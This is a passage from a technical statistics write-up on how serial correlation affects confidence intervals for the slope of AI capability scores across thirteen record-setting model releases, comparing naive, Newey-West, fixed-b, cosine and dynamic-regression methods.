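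where $r$ is the lag-one correlation, that is, the correlation between each deviation and the next.

The rule assumes evenly spaced data and correlation that shrinks by the same factor at each step: $r$, then $r^2$, then $r^3$. Each observation's correlations with itself and with everything before and after it then add up to

$$1+2(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

and dividing $n$ by this total gives $n_e$. As Moyhu's *Uncertainty of temperature trends* (2013) explains, using the whole infinite sum is a good approximation when the correlation dies out quickly compared with the length of the trend.

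Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences*, applied the rule to temperatures in different layers of the atmosphere between 1979 and 1993. Lag-one correlations in their seasonal data ranged from about 0.6 to 0.86, which reduced 60 seasons to between 5 and 15 effective ones. They used $n_e$ both to estimate the residual variance and to choose the multiplier from the t distribution. For one satellite record of the lower atmosphere, the 95% interval around a trend of −0.054 °C per decade widened from ±0.093 to ±0.304. When the years affected by volcanic eruptions were included, nearly all the cooling trends in the stratosphere were significant at the 10% level under the naive formula, but only one was significant after the adjustment.

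Even the adjusted test found trends too often in Santer and colleagues' simulations, although it did much better than the naive one. A later paper by Santer's group, quoted in Climate Audit's *Replicating Santer Tables 1 and 3* (2008), explains that the method tends to overestimate the effective sample size. It needs $r$, and estimates of $r$ from short series are too low. The result also depends on the averaging period. When Santer and colleagues averaged the same satellite record into 15 annual values instead of seasonal ones, the effective sample size rose from 9 to 12 and the interval shrank from ±0.304 to ±0.219.

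Bunde, a physicist who studies climate records, objects to the assumed form of the correlation. In a series with long-term memory, each value depends on all the earlier ones, and correlations fade much more slowly than $r, r^2, r^3$. He argues that fitting the lag-one model to such a series usually exaggerates both the trend and its significance. The two half-lives above also assume exponential decay, so they have the same weakness. If luck in AI development fades quickly at first and then slowly, the figure for 60 days could look right for neighbouring releases and still understate the uncertainty in the slope.

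The rule fails with only thirteen releases. A half-life of 60 days gives consecutive releases an average correlation of 0.57, and so an effective sample of 3.6. Santer and colleagues' version would then multiply the naive standard error by 2.6, whereas the exact calculation multiplies it by 1.7. With a half-life of 180 days, the average correlation is 0.82 and the effective sample is 1.3, which is fewer than the two points needed to draw a line, so the formula's standard error is undefined. The rule sums correlations as if the series continued far beyond its ends, which causes little error over decades of weather data but a large error over 21 months of model releases. It overstates the uncertainty here if given the true correlation, but can easily understate it if given an estimated one.

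### Why thirteen residuals cannot settle it

The obvious next step is to measure the correlation. For the thirteen residuals, the lag-one correlation is

$$r_1=\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{13} e_i e_{i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{13} e_i^2}=0.03,$$

where $e_i$ is the residual of release $i$. Read naively, this means there is nothing to correct: the effective sample size is 12.3, barely below thirteen.

But the sampling error of a lag-one correlation is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.28 here. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a range from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Over that range, the rule gives effective sample sizes from about 41 down to 3.6.

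Residuals have a lower correlation than the true deviations because they must balance around the fitted line, so low ones have to offset a high one. On these thirteen dates, independent deviations would give a residual correlation of about −0.15 on average, rather than zero. Deviations with a half-life of 60 days would give about 0.2, and those with a half-life of 180 days about 0.3. The three cases have very different implications for the slope, but the observed correlation of 0.03 is not far from any of these values, given a sampling error of 0.28.

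The correlation is also only 0.03 because two opposite patterns nearly cancel. The first five releases alternate above and below the line, so the products of their successive errors are strongly negative. Later neighbours tend to fall on the same side, and their positive products slightly outweigh the negative ones. Without GPT-5 Pro, which made the list by 0.29 points, the correlation drops to −0.24, so it is too sensitive to one marginal model for us to infer how long luck lasts.

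The standard formal test is no better. The Durbin-Watson statistic compares the squared changes between neighbouring residuals with the squared residuals themselves:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{n}(e_i-e_{i-1})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}.$$

The Durbin-Watson statistic $d$ is near 2 when the residuals have no lag-one correlation and falls towards 0 when neighbouring residuals are very similar. For the thirteen releases, $d$ is 1.90. The exact cut-off for the test depends on the data, so the usual tables give two bounds, which are 1.01 and 1.34 at the 5% level for thirteen observations and one explanatory variable. When that variable is as smooth as time, the cut-off is close to the upper bound. Since 1.90 is well above both bounds, the test does not reject independence.

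How reassuring that result is depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting real correlation. A $d$ of 1.34 corresponds to a residual correlation of about 0.25. Since a half-life of 60 days produces about 0.2 on average, the test would miss it roughly half the time. It would miss a half-life of 180 days at least a third of the time. These figures are rough because they come from a normal approximation, but they show that the test would quite often fail to reject independence when the naive interval had coverage below 60%. The test also ignores the dates, treating the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 the same as the 104 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

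A likelihood comparison computes how probable these residuals are under each assumption. It uses the dates and all the pairs of releases, so it draws more information from the data. The residuals are about 1.6 times as probable under independence as under a 60-day half-life, and about 2.8 times as probable as under a 180-day one. This is weak evidence for independence. Someone who began by thinking a 180-day half-life three times as likely as independence, because of how companies build their models, would now think the two about equally likely.

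Even this modest preference over the 180-day half-life depends largely on one pair of models. Relative to the line, o3 scored 1.8 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16 days earlier, which would be very unlikely if luck faded that slowly. But the 90% intervals for the two scores are 3.2 and 4.7 points wide, so measurement error could easily explain the whole gap. Measurement error can also hide persistence more generally. If each score combines slowly changing luck with independent measurement error, the measurement error makes neighbouring residuals look unrelated, while the luck still tilts the line.

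With fifty record-setting releases, the sampling error of the lag-one correlation would fall to 0.14, enough to detect a 60-day half-life fairly reliably. Collecting that many would take about seven years at the pace of this series, and the trend would have to stay straight throughout. Even an obvious break in the trend can leave the correlation low. Four consecutive releases lie about four points below the line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, yet the lag-one correlation of the line's eighteen residuals is only 0.12.

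## How Newey-West standard errors work, and what they do to a thirteen-release trend

Thirteen residuals are too few to tell how long good or bad luck lasts in AI development, so a standard error that doesn't depend on knowing this would help. Newey-West is the usual choice. It keeps the fitted line and uses the residuals to estimate how strongly neighbouring deviations move together. On the thirteen record-setting releases, it gives a standard error of 0.50 to 0.52 points a year, against 0.63 from the naive formula, so it narrows the confidence interval even though people use it to widen intervals.

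### The formula

Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, described the method in a working paper that became their 1987 article. The slope's true variance depends on the covariances between the releases' deviations from the true line. Nobody knows those covariances, so Newey and West put residuals in their place and stop after a few lags. For a trend line, the steps are:

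1. Multiply each release's centred date $x_i$ (its date minus the average date) by its residual $e_i$, to get a product $g_i = x_i e_i$.
2. Square the products and add them up.
3. For each lag $j$ from 1 to a chosen bandwidth $L$, multiply each product by the one $j$ releases earlier and add up the results. Weight that sum by $1 - j/(L+1)$ and double it, because each pair occurs twice in the variance.
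4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, divide by $(\sum x_i^2)^2$ and take the square root.

As a formula, the estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{NW}(b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2+2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{j}{L+1}\right)\sum_{i=j+1}^{n} g_i\,g_{i-j}}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The slope $b$ stays at 14.2 points a year whatever the bandwidth. With $L=0$ only the squared terms remain, so the standard error allows for uneven scatter but not for correlation. With $L=2$ the first and second lags get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Stock (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference*, writes the weights as $1-j/m$, so his $m=3$ means two lags here.

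### Why the weights fall, and what "consistent" means

Without the weights, the estimated variance could be negative. Suppose four products are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their squares sum to 4 and their lag-one products sum to −3, so an unweighted estimate with one lag would have a numerator of $4 + 2(-3) = -2$. With the Newey-West weight of one half, the numerator is $4 - 3 = 1$.

The weights prevent negative values in every data set, not just this one. Slide a window that is $L+1$ releases wide along the series, letting it hang over both ends, and add up the products inside it at each position. Then square those totals, add them together and divide by $L+1$. A pair of products $j$ releases apart falls inside the same window $L+1-j$ times, so the result has exactly the Newey-West weights:

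$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k}\left(g_k+g_{k+1}+\dots+g_{k+L}\right)^2,$$

where products beyond the ends of the series count as zero. A sum of squares can't be negative.

The "consistent" in HAC means that the estimate converges on the true variance as the series grows without limit, which doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from 13 observations. Convergence requires the bandwidth to grow with the sample, so that it eventually covers slowly fading correlation, but more slowly than the sample, so that the estimate at each lag still averages over many pairs of observations. A typical rule uses 2 lags for 13 observations (15% of the sample) and 8 for 1,000 (under 1%).

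### How many lags

The common rules nearly agree for thirteen releases:

- The rule $4(n/100)^{2/9}$ gives 2.5, or two lags after rounding down. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, attributes it to Newey and West's later work on choosing the bandwidth.
- The rule $0.75\,n^{1/3}$ gives 1.8, or two lags after rounding up. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, call this the textbook version.
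- A third rule, $n^{1/4}$, gives 1.9.

The 0.75 in the textbook rule hides an assumption about the correlation. It comes from a formula that the econometrician Donald Andrews published in 1991. If $\phi$ is the correlation between one product and the next, and correlation fades by that factor at each step, the formula is

$$L=1.1447\left(\frac{4\phi^2 n}{(1-\phi^2)^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Setting $\phi=0.25$ gives the textbook rule. For thirteen releases, the formula gives about three lags when $\phi$ is 0.5, five when it is 0.7, and twelve, the maximum possible, when it is 0.9. The right bandwidth therefore depends on the persistence $\phi$, which thirteen residuals are too few to estimate reliably.

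Software can estimate the bandwidth from the data instead. West and Newey (1995), in *Automatic Lag Selection in Covariance Matrix Estimation*, proposed a method that performed "tolerably well" in simulations, although tests based on it still rejected at the wrong rate. Programs also differ in what they do before applying the weights. Some use prewhitening, which removes some of the correlation with a simple autoregression and puts its effect back afterwards. According to R Documentation's *NeweyWest*, users must switch this off to get the 1987 estimator. Anyone who reports a Newey-West standard error should therefore also report the number of lags and any such adjustments.

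### The thirteen products

These are the ingredients for the running example. Like the other results for this series, they are new calculations from Epoch AI's scores.

| Release | Centred date (days) | Residual (points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −359 | −0.66 | 236 |
| o1 | −263 | 1.65 | −432 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −159 | −0.43 | 69 |
| o3 | −143 | 1.38 | −196 |
| o3-pro | −88 | −0.31 | 27 |
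| GPT-5 | −30 | −0.07 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31 | −2.15 | −68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | −1.01 | −74 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 96 | 0.11 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 152 | −0.92 | −140 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 180 | 0.32 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 229 | 1.58 | 363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 276 | 0.53 | 145 |

Before rounding, the squares of the products add up to 471,917. The sums at lags one, two and three are −81,918, 68,382 and −58,138. With two lags, the numerator is

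$$471{,}917+2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}(-81{,}918)+\tfrac{1}{3}(68{,}382)\right)=408{,}281.$$

Its square root is 639. Dividing by $\sum x_i^2$, which is 452,049, gives a standard error of 0.00141 points a day, or 0.52 points a year. Some programs also multiply the variance by $n/(n-2)$, here 13/11, because the line's slope and intercept are both estimated from the data.

| Lags | Numerator | Standard error (points a year) | With the $n/(n-2)$ adjustment |
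|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 471,917 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 389,999 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 408,281 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 388,353 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With two lags and the normal multiplier of 1.96, the 95% interval is 13.2 to 15.2 points a year, compared with the naive 12.8 to 15.6. The adjustment and the larger multiplier of 2.20 widen it to 12.9 to 15.4, which is still narrower than the naive interval. With more lags, the unadjusted standard error falls further, to 0.48 with five and 0.39 with all twelve.

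### Why the correction shrinks the interval

Part of the reason is that least squares always chooses the slope that makes the products add up to exactly zero. The square of their total is therefore also zero. That square equals the sum of the squared products plus twice the lagged sums over all twelve lags, so the lagged sums must add up to minus half the sum of squares (−235,958 here), however strongly the true deviations are correlated. In a series of a thousand observations, this negative total is spread over 999 lags and barely affects the first few. With thirteen releases, it is spread over only twelve lags, so two or three of them account for a substantial share.

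The fitted line also follows the releases at the ends of the series most closely, which makes their residuals too small. If the deviations were independent, o1-mini's squared residual would average 64% of the true variance, while GPT-5's, near the middle, would average 92%. The naive formula corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by 11 instead of 13. Newey-West multiplies each squared residual by the release's squared distance from the average date, so it gives the most weight to the residuals that have shrunk the most. This lowers the standard error to 0.56 even before any lags are included.

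A few releases also dominate the sums. o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro account for two-thirds of the sum of squares. GPT-5 Pro has the largest residual but contributes only 1%, because it came out close to the average date. At lag one, the pair of o1-mini and o1 contributes −101,826, and the other eleven pairs together contribute about +19,900. The lag-one sum is therefore negative only because o1-mini, a small model, lies below the line and o1, a full-sized one, lies above it. If o1-mini had scored one point higher, which is still inside its 90% interval, the lag-one sum would have been about +30,000. The two-lag standard error would then have been 0.54, still below the naive one.

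Some shrinkage would be expected even with a different set of scores. We can calculate the exact average of each variance estimate from the thirteen dates and an assumed correlation. The table shows that average as a share of the slope's true variance, for independent deviations and for the two half-lives considered earlier. The Newey-West figures leave out the $n/(n-2)$ adjustment.

| Half-life of a deviation | Naive | Newey-West, 1 lag | 2 lags | 3 lags |
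|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 100% | 62% | 52% | 44% |
| 60 days | 33% | 31% | 30% | 27% |
| 180 days | 14% | 16% | 16% | 15% |

Newey-West with two lags estimates about half the true variance on average when the errors are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, its estimate is about as low as the naive formula's. The adjustment raises the two-lag figures only to 61%, 35% and 19% of the true variance.

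These averages set an upper limit on coverage. With independent normal deviations, two lags and a multiplier of 1.96, a nominal 95% interval contains the true slope at most 84% of the time, and noise in the variance estimate lowers that further. A similar calculation, also before allowing for that noise, gives roughly 70% for the 60-day half-life and 55% for the 180-day one. The naive interval, with its multiplier of 2.20, contains the true slope 95%, about 76% and about 57% of the time in the same three cases. On these dates, the textbook correction is therefore worse than no correction if the deviations are independent, and no better under either half-life.

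### Coverage in simulations

Longer series reduce these problems, but only slowly. Lazarus and colleagues simulated regressions with 200 observations, in which both the explanatory variable and the errors were serially correlated, and used textbook Newey-West standard errors with normal critical values. When the correlation between successive products of the explanatory variable and the error was 0.3, the nominal 95% interval covered the true value 91.2% of the time. Coverage fell to 88.6% at a correlation of 0.5 and 82.0% at 0.7.

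Coverage gets worse as the correlation between successive errors rises. *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Standard Errors* (2008), lecture notes from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives results for estimating an average from 250 observations, with the bandwidth estimated from the data. A nominal 90% interval contained the true average 85% of the time when the correlation was 0.5, 67% at 0.9 and 54% at 0.95. At 0.9, doubling the number of lags raised coverage to 75%. Modelling the correlation with a fitted autoregression raised it to 85%, although the simulated errors did follow an autoregression.

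More lags help here because the standard rules choose too few for accurate coverage. As Stock explains, the rules minimise the mean squared error of the variance estimate, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. The error in coverage depends on the bias itself. If the variance estimate is 10% too low on average, the squared bias is only 0.01, so it has little effect on the number of lags chosen, but the confidence interval is about 5% too short. Larger bandwidths need different critical values because they make the variance estimate noisier.

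Müller (2014) argues in *HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series* that the usual corrections perform poorly in small samples when autocorrelation is strong. Sun (2014) replied in *Comment on "HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series"* with simulations of several related estimators on 200 observations, using critical values that already allowed for a noisy variance estimate. With a correlation of 0.95 between successive errors, nominal 95% intervals from three versions that differed only in how much they smoothed covered the true value between 45% and 74% of the time. At 0.99, coverage fell to between 18% and 37%. When a deviation lasts for much of the sample, even 200 observations contain only a few independent deviations, and no weighting of short lags can make up for the missing information.

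None of those three designs fits a line to calendar time. Health researchers have tested that case, because they often fit trends before and after a policy change to see whether the level or slope shifted. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated 800 such scenarios in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, with 10,000 data sets for each. The series had between 6 and 100 points and lag-one correlations from 0 to 0.8. Every method they tried underestimated the correlation, and they warn that the intervals will generally be too narrow. For series of fewer than 12 points, they preferred ordinary least squares with no correction. Thirteen releases are close to that threshold, though it doesn't carry over exactly to a single line because their model estimates four quantities rather than two.

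Newey-West standard errors didn't become more reliable with longer series in these trend regressions when the correlation was strong. Turner and colleagues used one lag and found no improvement with length at high correlations. Linden compared trends in a treated group and a control group, with errors that depended on two or three earlier values. When the errors were highly persistent, coverage of the nominal 95% Newey-West interval fell as the series grew, to 45–50% at 100 periods. Prais-Winsten regression, which models the correlation directly, kept coverage at 91–94% in the same setting. Coverage can fall with length because persistent errors have more time to accumulate in a longer series, while the bandwidth hardly grows. Linden's rule allows two lags for 10 periods and only four for 100.

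### Where Newey-West does well

The method is much better suited to long series in which correlation fades within a few observations. The 91.2% coverage at a correlation of 0.3 is close to nominal for a formula that uses no model of the errors. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that intervals based on Newey-West weights worked well when the time series was long. *Time series analysis in health research*, an overview of methods, describes Newey-West as particularly useful for evaluating policies and notes that it leaves the regression unchanged and needs only weak assumptions about the correlation. Prais-Winsten regression and other models of the errors require the analyst to choose a form for the correlation and can mislead if that form is wrong.

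Newey-West also allows for scatter that changes over time in an unknown way. The naive formula applies one typical residual to every date, which is questionable for capability scores because Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Newey-West uses each residual at its own date, so if the scatter were greatest at the ends of a series, where it affects the slope most, the standard error would rise. With several hundred observations, many residuals near each end would contribute to that estimate, but in the thirteen-release series only o1-mini and o1 come from the first six months.

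## Repairs to HAC intervals for short series, and their limits

Newey-West intervals fail on short series because the variance estimate is usually too low and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the noise in that estimate. Econometricians have worked on both problems since about 2000, and their repairs help on the thirteen releases. One repair gives a 95% interval of 11.3 to 17.1 points a year, which is twice as wide as the naive one, and serial correlation reduces its coverage much less. The interval still isn't honest, and a theorem shows that no multiplier can make it honest unless the analyst limits how persistent the errors may be.

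### Fixed-b critical values

The standard argument for HAC standard errors assumes a sample so large that the variance estimate no longer varies, so the analyst can treat it as the true variance and use the normal multiplier. In 2000, Nicholas Kiefer, Timothy Vogelsang and Helle Bunzel dropped this assumption for the case where the estimator uses every available lag. Kiefer and Vogelsang extended the idea in 2005 to any bandwidth that is a fixed share $b$ of the sample, which is why the theory is called fixed-b.

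If the bandwidth stays at a fixed fraction $b$ of the sample, say 40%, the variance estimate does not converge to a fixed value, however long the series. In large samples it behaves like the true variance times a random factor. The distribution of that factor depends on $b$ and the weights, but not on the form of the correlation, provided the correlation fades well within the sample. Kiefer and Vogelsang could therefore simulate the ratio of the estimation error to its standard error and obtain multipliers that apply to any such series. With Newey-West weights, the 95% multiplier rises from 1.96 when $b$ is close to zero to about 3.1 at $b=0.38$ and 4.8 at $b=1$.

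Fixed-b multipliers make large bandwidths usable, so the analyst can count more lags and reduce the bias. According to *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity* (2021), many simulations have found them more accurate than the usual HAC approach for stationary data with strong dependence. They aren't a cure, though. In simulations for *Bootstrap Inference with a Randomly Assigned Regressor* (2026), they helped most when the bandwidth was a large share of the sample, and in some cases they moved the false rejection rate further from its 5% target. (The false rejection rate is the share of samples in which a 95% interval misses the true value, so it equals one minus coverage.)

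### Two cosines and a multiplier of 4.30

Lazarus and colleagues turned this theory into two rules for everyday use. One keeps the Newey-West weights but sets the bandwidth to $1.3\sqrt{n}$, with fixed-b multipliers. For 200 observations, that is 19 instead of the textbook 5. The other replaces the lags with an equal-weighted cosine estimator, which measures how strongly the products $g_i$ (centred date times residual) follow a few slow waves:

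$$\Lambda_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j(i-\tfrac12)}{n}\right),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(b)=\frac{(2/\nu)\sum_{j=1}^{\nu}\Lambda_j^2}{\left(\sum x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The wave with $j=1$ completes half a cycle over the series, and the one with $j=2$ a full cycle. Slow waves matter because long runs of errors above or below the trend tilt a fitted line most. Each wave gives roughly one independent estimate of the variance, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The recommended number of waves is $0.4\,n^{2/3}$, rounded down.

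Both rules deliberately balance accuracy in the false rejection rate against power, the ability to detect a real effect. Lazarus and colleagues minimised a loss that puts 90% of its weight on error in the false rejection rate and 10% on lost power. In their simulated regressions, the larger bandwidth raised coverage from the textbook method's 91.2% to 93.3% at the weakest correlation and from 82.0% to 89.2% at the strongest. The cosines raised it to 93.8% and 90.3%. The loss of power was small. When they tested averages on data modelled on 207 US economic series, the cosine test lost at most 8 percentage points of power for 95% of the series, compared with 3 for the textbook method. Using every lag, as in the original proposal of 2000, lost 23 points in a similar test with a correlation of 0.7.

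With thirteen releases there is much less to work with. The first rule gives a bandwidth of 5, which means four lags. The standard error is then 0.49 points a year, and a multiplier of 3.1 gives an interval of 12.6 to 15.7, almost the same as the naive 12.8 to 15.6. The second rule gives $0.4\times 13^{2/3}=2.2$, so two cosines, and the multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 4.30. For the two waves, $\Lambda_1$ is −655 and $\Lambda_2$ is 515. The standard error is 0.67, and the interval is 14.2 ± 2.9. (These and the later figures for the series are again new calculations.)

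An average of only two squared numbers is very unstable. About one time in ten, it gives a standard error less than a third of its typical size, so the multiplier has to be large enough to allow for that. Slightly different scores could produce a much shorter or longer interval.

Lazarus and colleagues do not claim that their rules work for trends. They assume a regressor that fluctuates around a stable level, rule out persistence above a correlation of 0.7 and warn that highly persistent regressors are outside their scope. A calendar date never returns to its average, so it is about as persistent as a regressor can be. But for the thirteen actual dates, we can work out the coverage exactly if the deviations are normal and their correlation halves at a fixed rate:

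| Half-life of a deviation | Naive interval | Two cosines, multiplier 4.30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 95% | 91% |
| 60 days | about 76% | 89% |
| 180 days | about 57% | 83% |
| Never fades | about 40% | 71% |

The cosine interval has slightly lower coverage than the naive interval when the deviations are independent and much higher coverage when they aren't, so it is the better choice if we don't know how long deviations persist. With independent deviations, it would be only about 30% longer than the naive interval on average, although it is twice as long for the actual scores.

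### Why a trend needs its own critical values

Even with independent deviations, the cosine interval has 91% coverage rather than 95%, because its multiplier comes from the wrong distribution. The products $g_i$ behave in much the same way throughout the sample when the regressor is an ordinary one, but with a trend they are small in the middle and large at the ends, where the fitted line also follows the scores most closely. Least squares has already removed part of the slow movement that the cosines measure, so with these dates the variance estimate averages only 53% of the true variance.

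Bunzel and Vogelsang (2003), in *Powerful Trend Function Tests That are Robust to Strong Serial Correlation*, pointed out that the existing fixed-b results did not apply to trends and derived the distributions that do. They also wanted multipliers that would still work if shocks never faded. Their solution is to divide the test statistic by a penalty that stays near 1 when the residuals keep crossing the line and grows when they wander. One version measures wandering by the running totals of the residuals, $S_i=e_1+\dots+e_i$, and lengthens the interval by the factor

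$$\exp\!\left(c\,\frac{\sum S_i^2}{n^2\sum e_i^2}\right).$$

For a 95% interval around a slope, with a bandwidth of 16% of the sample, they give a multiplier of 3.04 and $c=241.5$.

In long series the penalty is close to 1 unless shocks persist. In a series of thirteen observations, even independent residuals have running totals large enough to multiply the width of the interval by about four. For the actual residuals the factor is 12.6, which widens the interval from 12.4 to 15.9 points a year to −8 to 37, so it doesn't rule out that capabilities were falling. The multipliers assume even spacing, so this is only a rough guide. Another version of the penalty compares the straight line with a ninth-degree polynomial, which would leave three degrees of freedom.

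Their simulations start at 50 observations, where the tests mostly reject too rarely. But when permanent shocks were mixed with a lot of temporary noise, a nominal 5% test with the running-total penalty rejected 12.6% of the time at 50 observations, and the polynomial version rejected 19% of the time. This happens because the noise keeps the penalty low. AI scores could have the same problem, since measurement error in the benchmarks could hide lasting luck in model development. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor offer a trend interval that needs only normal multipliers whether or not shocks fade, but that guarantee is also for large samples.

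Prewhitening addresses the bias by removing some of the correlation before applying the HAC formula and restoring it afterwards. Restoring it divides the variance by $(1-\hat\rho)^2$, where $\hat\rho$ is the coefficient of an autoregression fitted to the products. If $\hat\rho$ is 0.7, this multiplies the variance by about 11, which a few weighted lags could hardly achieve. *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021) reports that its prewhitened estimators are competitive with fixed-b tests in controlling false rejections. However, the method needs a good estimate of $\rho$. Because the estimate from the thirteen products is negative, about −0.18, prewhitening shrinks the standard error to roughly 0.45 points a year.

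### When no multiplier is large enough

All these repairs leave some shortfall in coverage, and the shortfall can be total. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013), in *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, studied how such tests perform under the least favourable error process in a class, the same standard that an honest interval has to meet. It is enough for the class to contain the first-order autoregressions, in which each error is the previous one multiplied by a constant between -1 and 1, plus a new shock. In most regression problems, the usual tests then have a worst-case false rejection rate of 100%, a worst-case power of zero, or both. These results hold for any sample size and cover Newey-West and fixed-b tests as well as methods that model the correlation explicitly.

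First-order autoregressive errors do not reduce the coverage of intervals for a trend's slope to zero. As the fraction of each error that carries over to the next approaches 1, the errors over a short period become almost constant, and a constant does not affect the slope estimate. The remaining variation behaves like a random walk, which is why the cosine interval's coverage in the table above falls no lower than 71%.

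Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2017), in *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, found that complete failure requires errors with momentum. A second-order autoregression can supply it:

$$u_i = 2r\,u_{i-1} - r^2 u_{i-2} + \text{shock}_i.$$

When $r$ is close to 1, the errors keep moving in the same direction, so over thirteen observations they form nearly a straight line with a random slope. The fitted line absorbs that slope and leaves tiny residuals. The estimated slope is then far from the true one and its standard error is close to zero, so even multiplying the standard error by 400 leaves the interval too narrow to include the true slope.

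If the errors can follow any stationary second-order autoregression, the worst-case false rejection rate for a trend coefficient is 100% at every critical value. This holds for the uncorrected test, for Newey-West with a fixed bandwidth and for fixed-b tests. Adding some independent noise to those processes extends the result to a standard prewhitened test and to Bunzel and Vogelsang's tests, including the versions that choose their settings from the data. Bunzel and Vogelsang designed their tests to be robust to strong correlation, but their guarantee applies to each process separately as the sample grows, so no single sample size is guaranteed to be large enough for all of them. The proofs use evenly spaced dates, but the mechanism, an error that resembles a trend, doesn't depend on the spacing.

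A workable critical value exists if the class excludes errors that come too close to sloping straight lines. *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2016), a companion paper, gives conditions for this, and free software implements its method. However, Pötscher and Preinerstorfer show that, under fairly general conditions, a critical value that keeps the worst-case false rejection rate below 100% also lets the test's power fall to zero for some processes in the class. The multiplier that protects against the worst process can therefore produce uselessly long intervals under another.

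### Are errors like that plausible for AI releases?

A fair objection is that nobody believes in the worst case, since luck in AI development doesn't keep moving in one direction forever and rivals copy successful methods. The class contains every second-order autoregression because it was chosen to avoid strong assumptions, but an analyst who knows something about the industry can make stronger ones.

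This deals with the 100% figure but not the problem behind it, because an interval can fail long before the errors become that extreme. Suppose that some temporary condition, such as a stock of easy improvements to reasoning training, raised or lowered the rate of progress by a random amount throughout these 21 months. Suppose also that this amount has a standard deviation of 2 points a year and that deviations from the trend are otherwise independent. The condition would change the fitted slope without changing the residuals. The naive interval would then cover the underlying rate just under half the time, and the cosine interval about 55% of the time. Even an analyst who knew the standard deviation would need an interval from about 10 to 18 points a year.

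Two points a year is not extreme for the ECI, whose slope rose by nearly 8 points a year when reasoning models arrived. Forecasters disagree about whether that change is permanent or a long burst, and the residuals around a line fitted only to data since the change contain no information about which it is.

The objection is stronger when the target is the past slope. An analyst can define the rate between September 2024 and June 2026 to include any advantage that lasted throughout the period. That advantage then no longer counts as error, so the definition excludes errors with extreme momentum from the class. To use the interval for the rate in 2027, the analyst would have to allow for those errors again.

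### The price of each assumption

Without momentum, the thirteen dates allow us to calculate how large the multiplier must be. The table assumes normal deviations whose correlation fades exponentially, and finds the multiplier that gives the cosine interval 95% coverage at the longest half-life allowed:

| Longest half-life allowed | Multiplier needed | 95% interval (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
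| None (independent) | 6.0 | 10.2 to 18.2 |
| 60 days | 6.5 | 9.8 to 18.5 |
| 180 days | 8.6 | 8.4 to 20.0 |
| No limit | 12.7 | 5.6 to 22.7 |

The last interval includes 6.4, the slope from before reasoning models. Using two cosines is an inefficient way to get this protection, because the naive standard error can also have an enlarged multiplier once the analyst has declared a class, and it uses eleven degrees of freedom instead of two. If luck never faded, the true standard error would be about 3.9 times the naive one. The interval would then need to be somewhat wider than 9.3 to 19.0, but it would still be shorter than the cosine interval in the last row.

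Any HAC interval for this slope therefore depends on the limits the analyst sets on how long a deviation can last and how its correlation fades. To rule out errors that imitate a trend, the analyst must also cap how far a temporary episode could have moved the rate, or count such episodes as part of the slope. A reader who accepts a half-life of up to 180 days and no momentum can take 8.4 to 20.0 as an honest interval. A reader who thinks the reasoning era may itself be a temporary burst needs a wider interval, and must base the extra width on a judgement about AI development rather than on the residuals.

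## How dynamic regression works, and when it beats a corrected standard error

Dynamic regression uses the previous score to help predict the present one, rather than correcting the standard error of a fitted line. It therefore estimates from the data how much luck carries over from one release to the next. For the thirteen record-setting releases, this gives a slope of 13.5 points a year and a 95% interval of 10.7 to 16.4, about twice as wide as the naive one. This interval probably still doesn't allow enough for serial correlation, because it relies on an estimate of persistence that is probably too low. A more careful calculation from the same regression gives an interval with no useful lower limit.

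### From the equation to the slope

The simplest version has one lag:

$$y_i = a + \rho\,y_{i-1} + c\,t_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the score of release $i$, $t_i$ is its date and $\varepsilon_i$ is a new shock, independent of earlier ones. The lag coefficient $\rho$ measures persistence. If it is 0.5, half of a lucky deviation is still there at the next release and a quarter at the one after. If it is 0, the equation is an ordinary trend line.

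The coefficient $c$ is not the rate of progress, because each score also inherits part of the previous score's rise. To find the rate, suppose that the shocks stop and that releases arrive at equal gaps of length $h$. The scores settle onto a line $\alpha + \beta t$, and the equation has to hold all along it:

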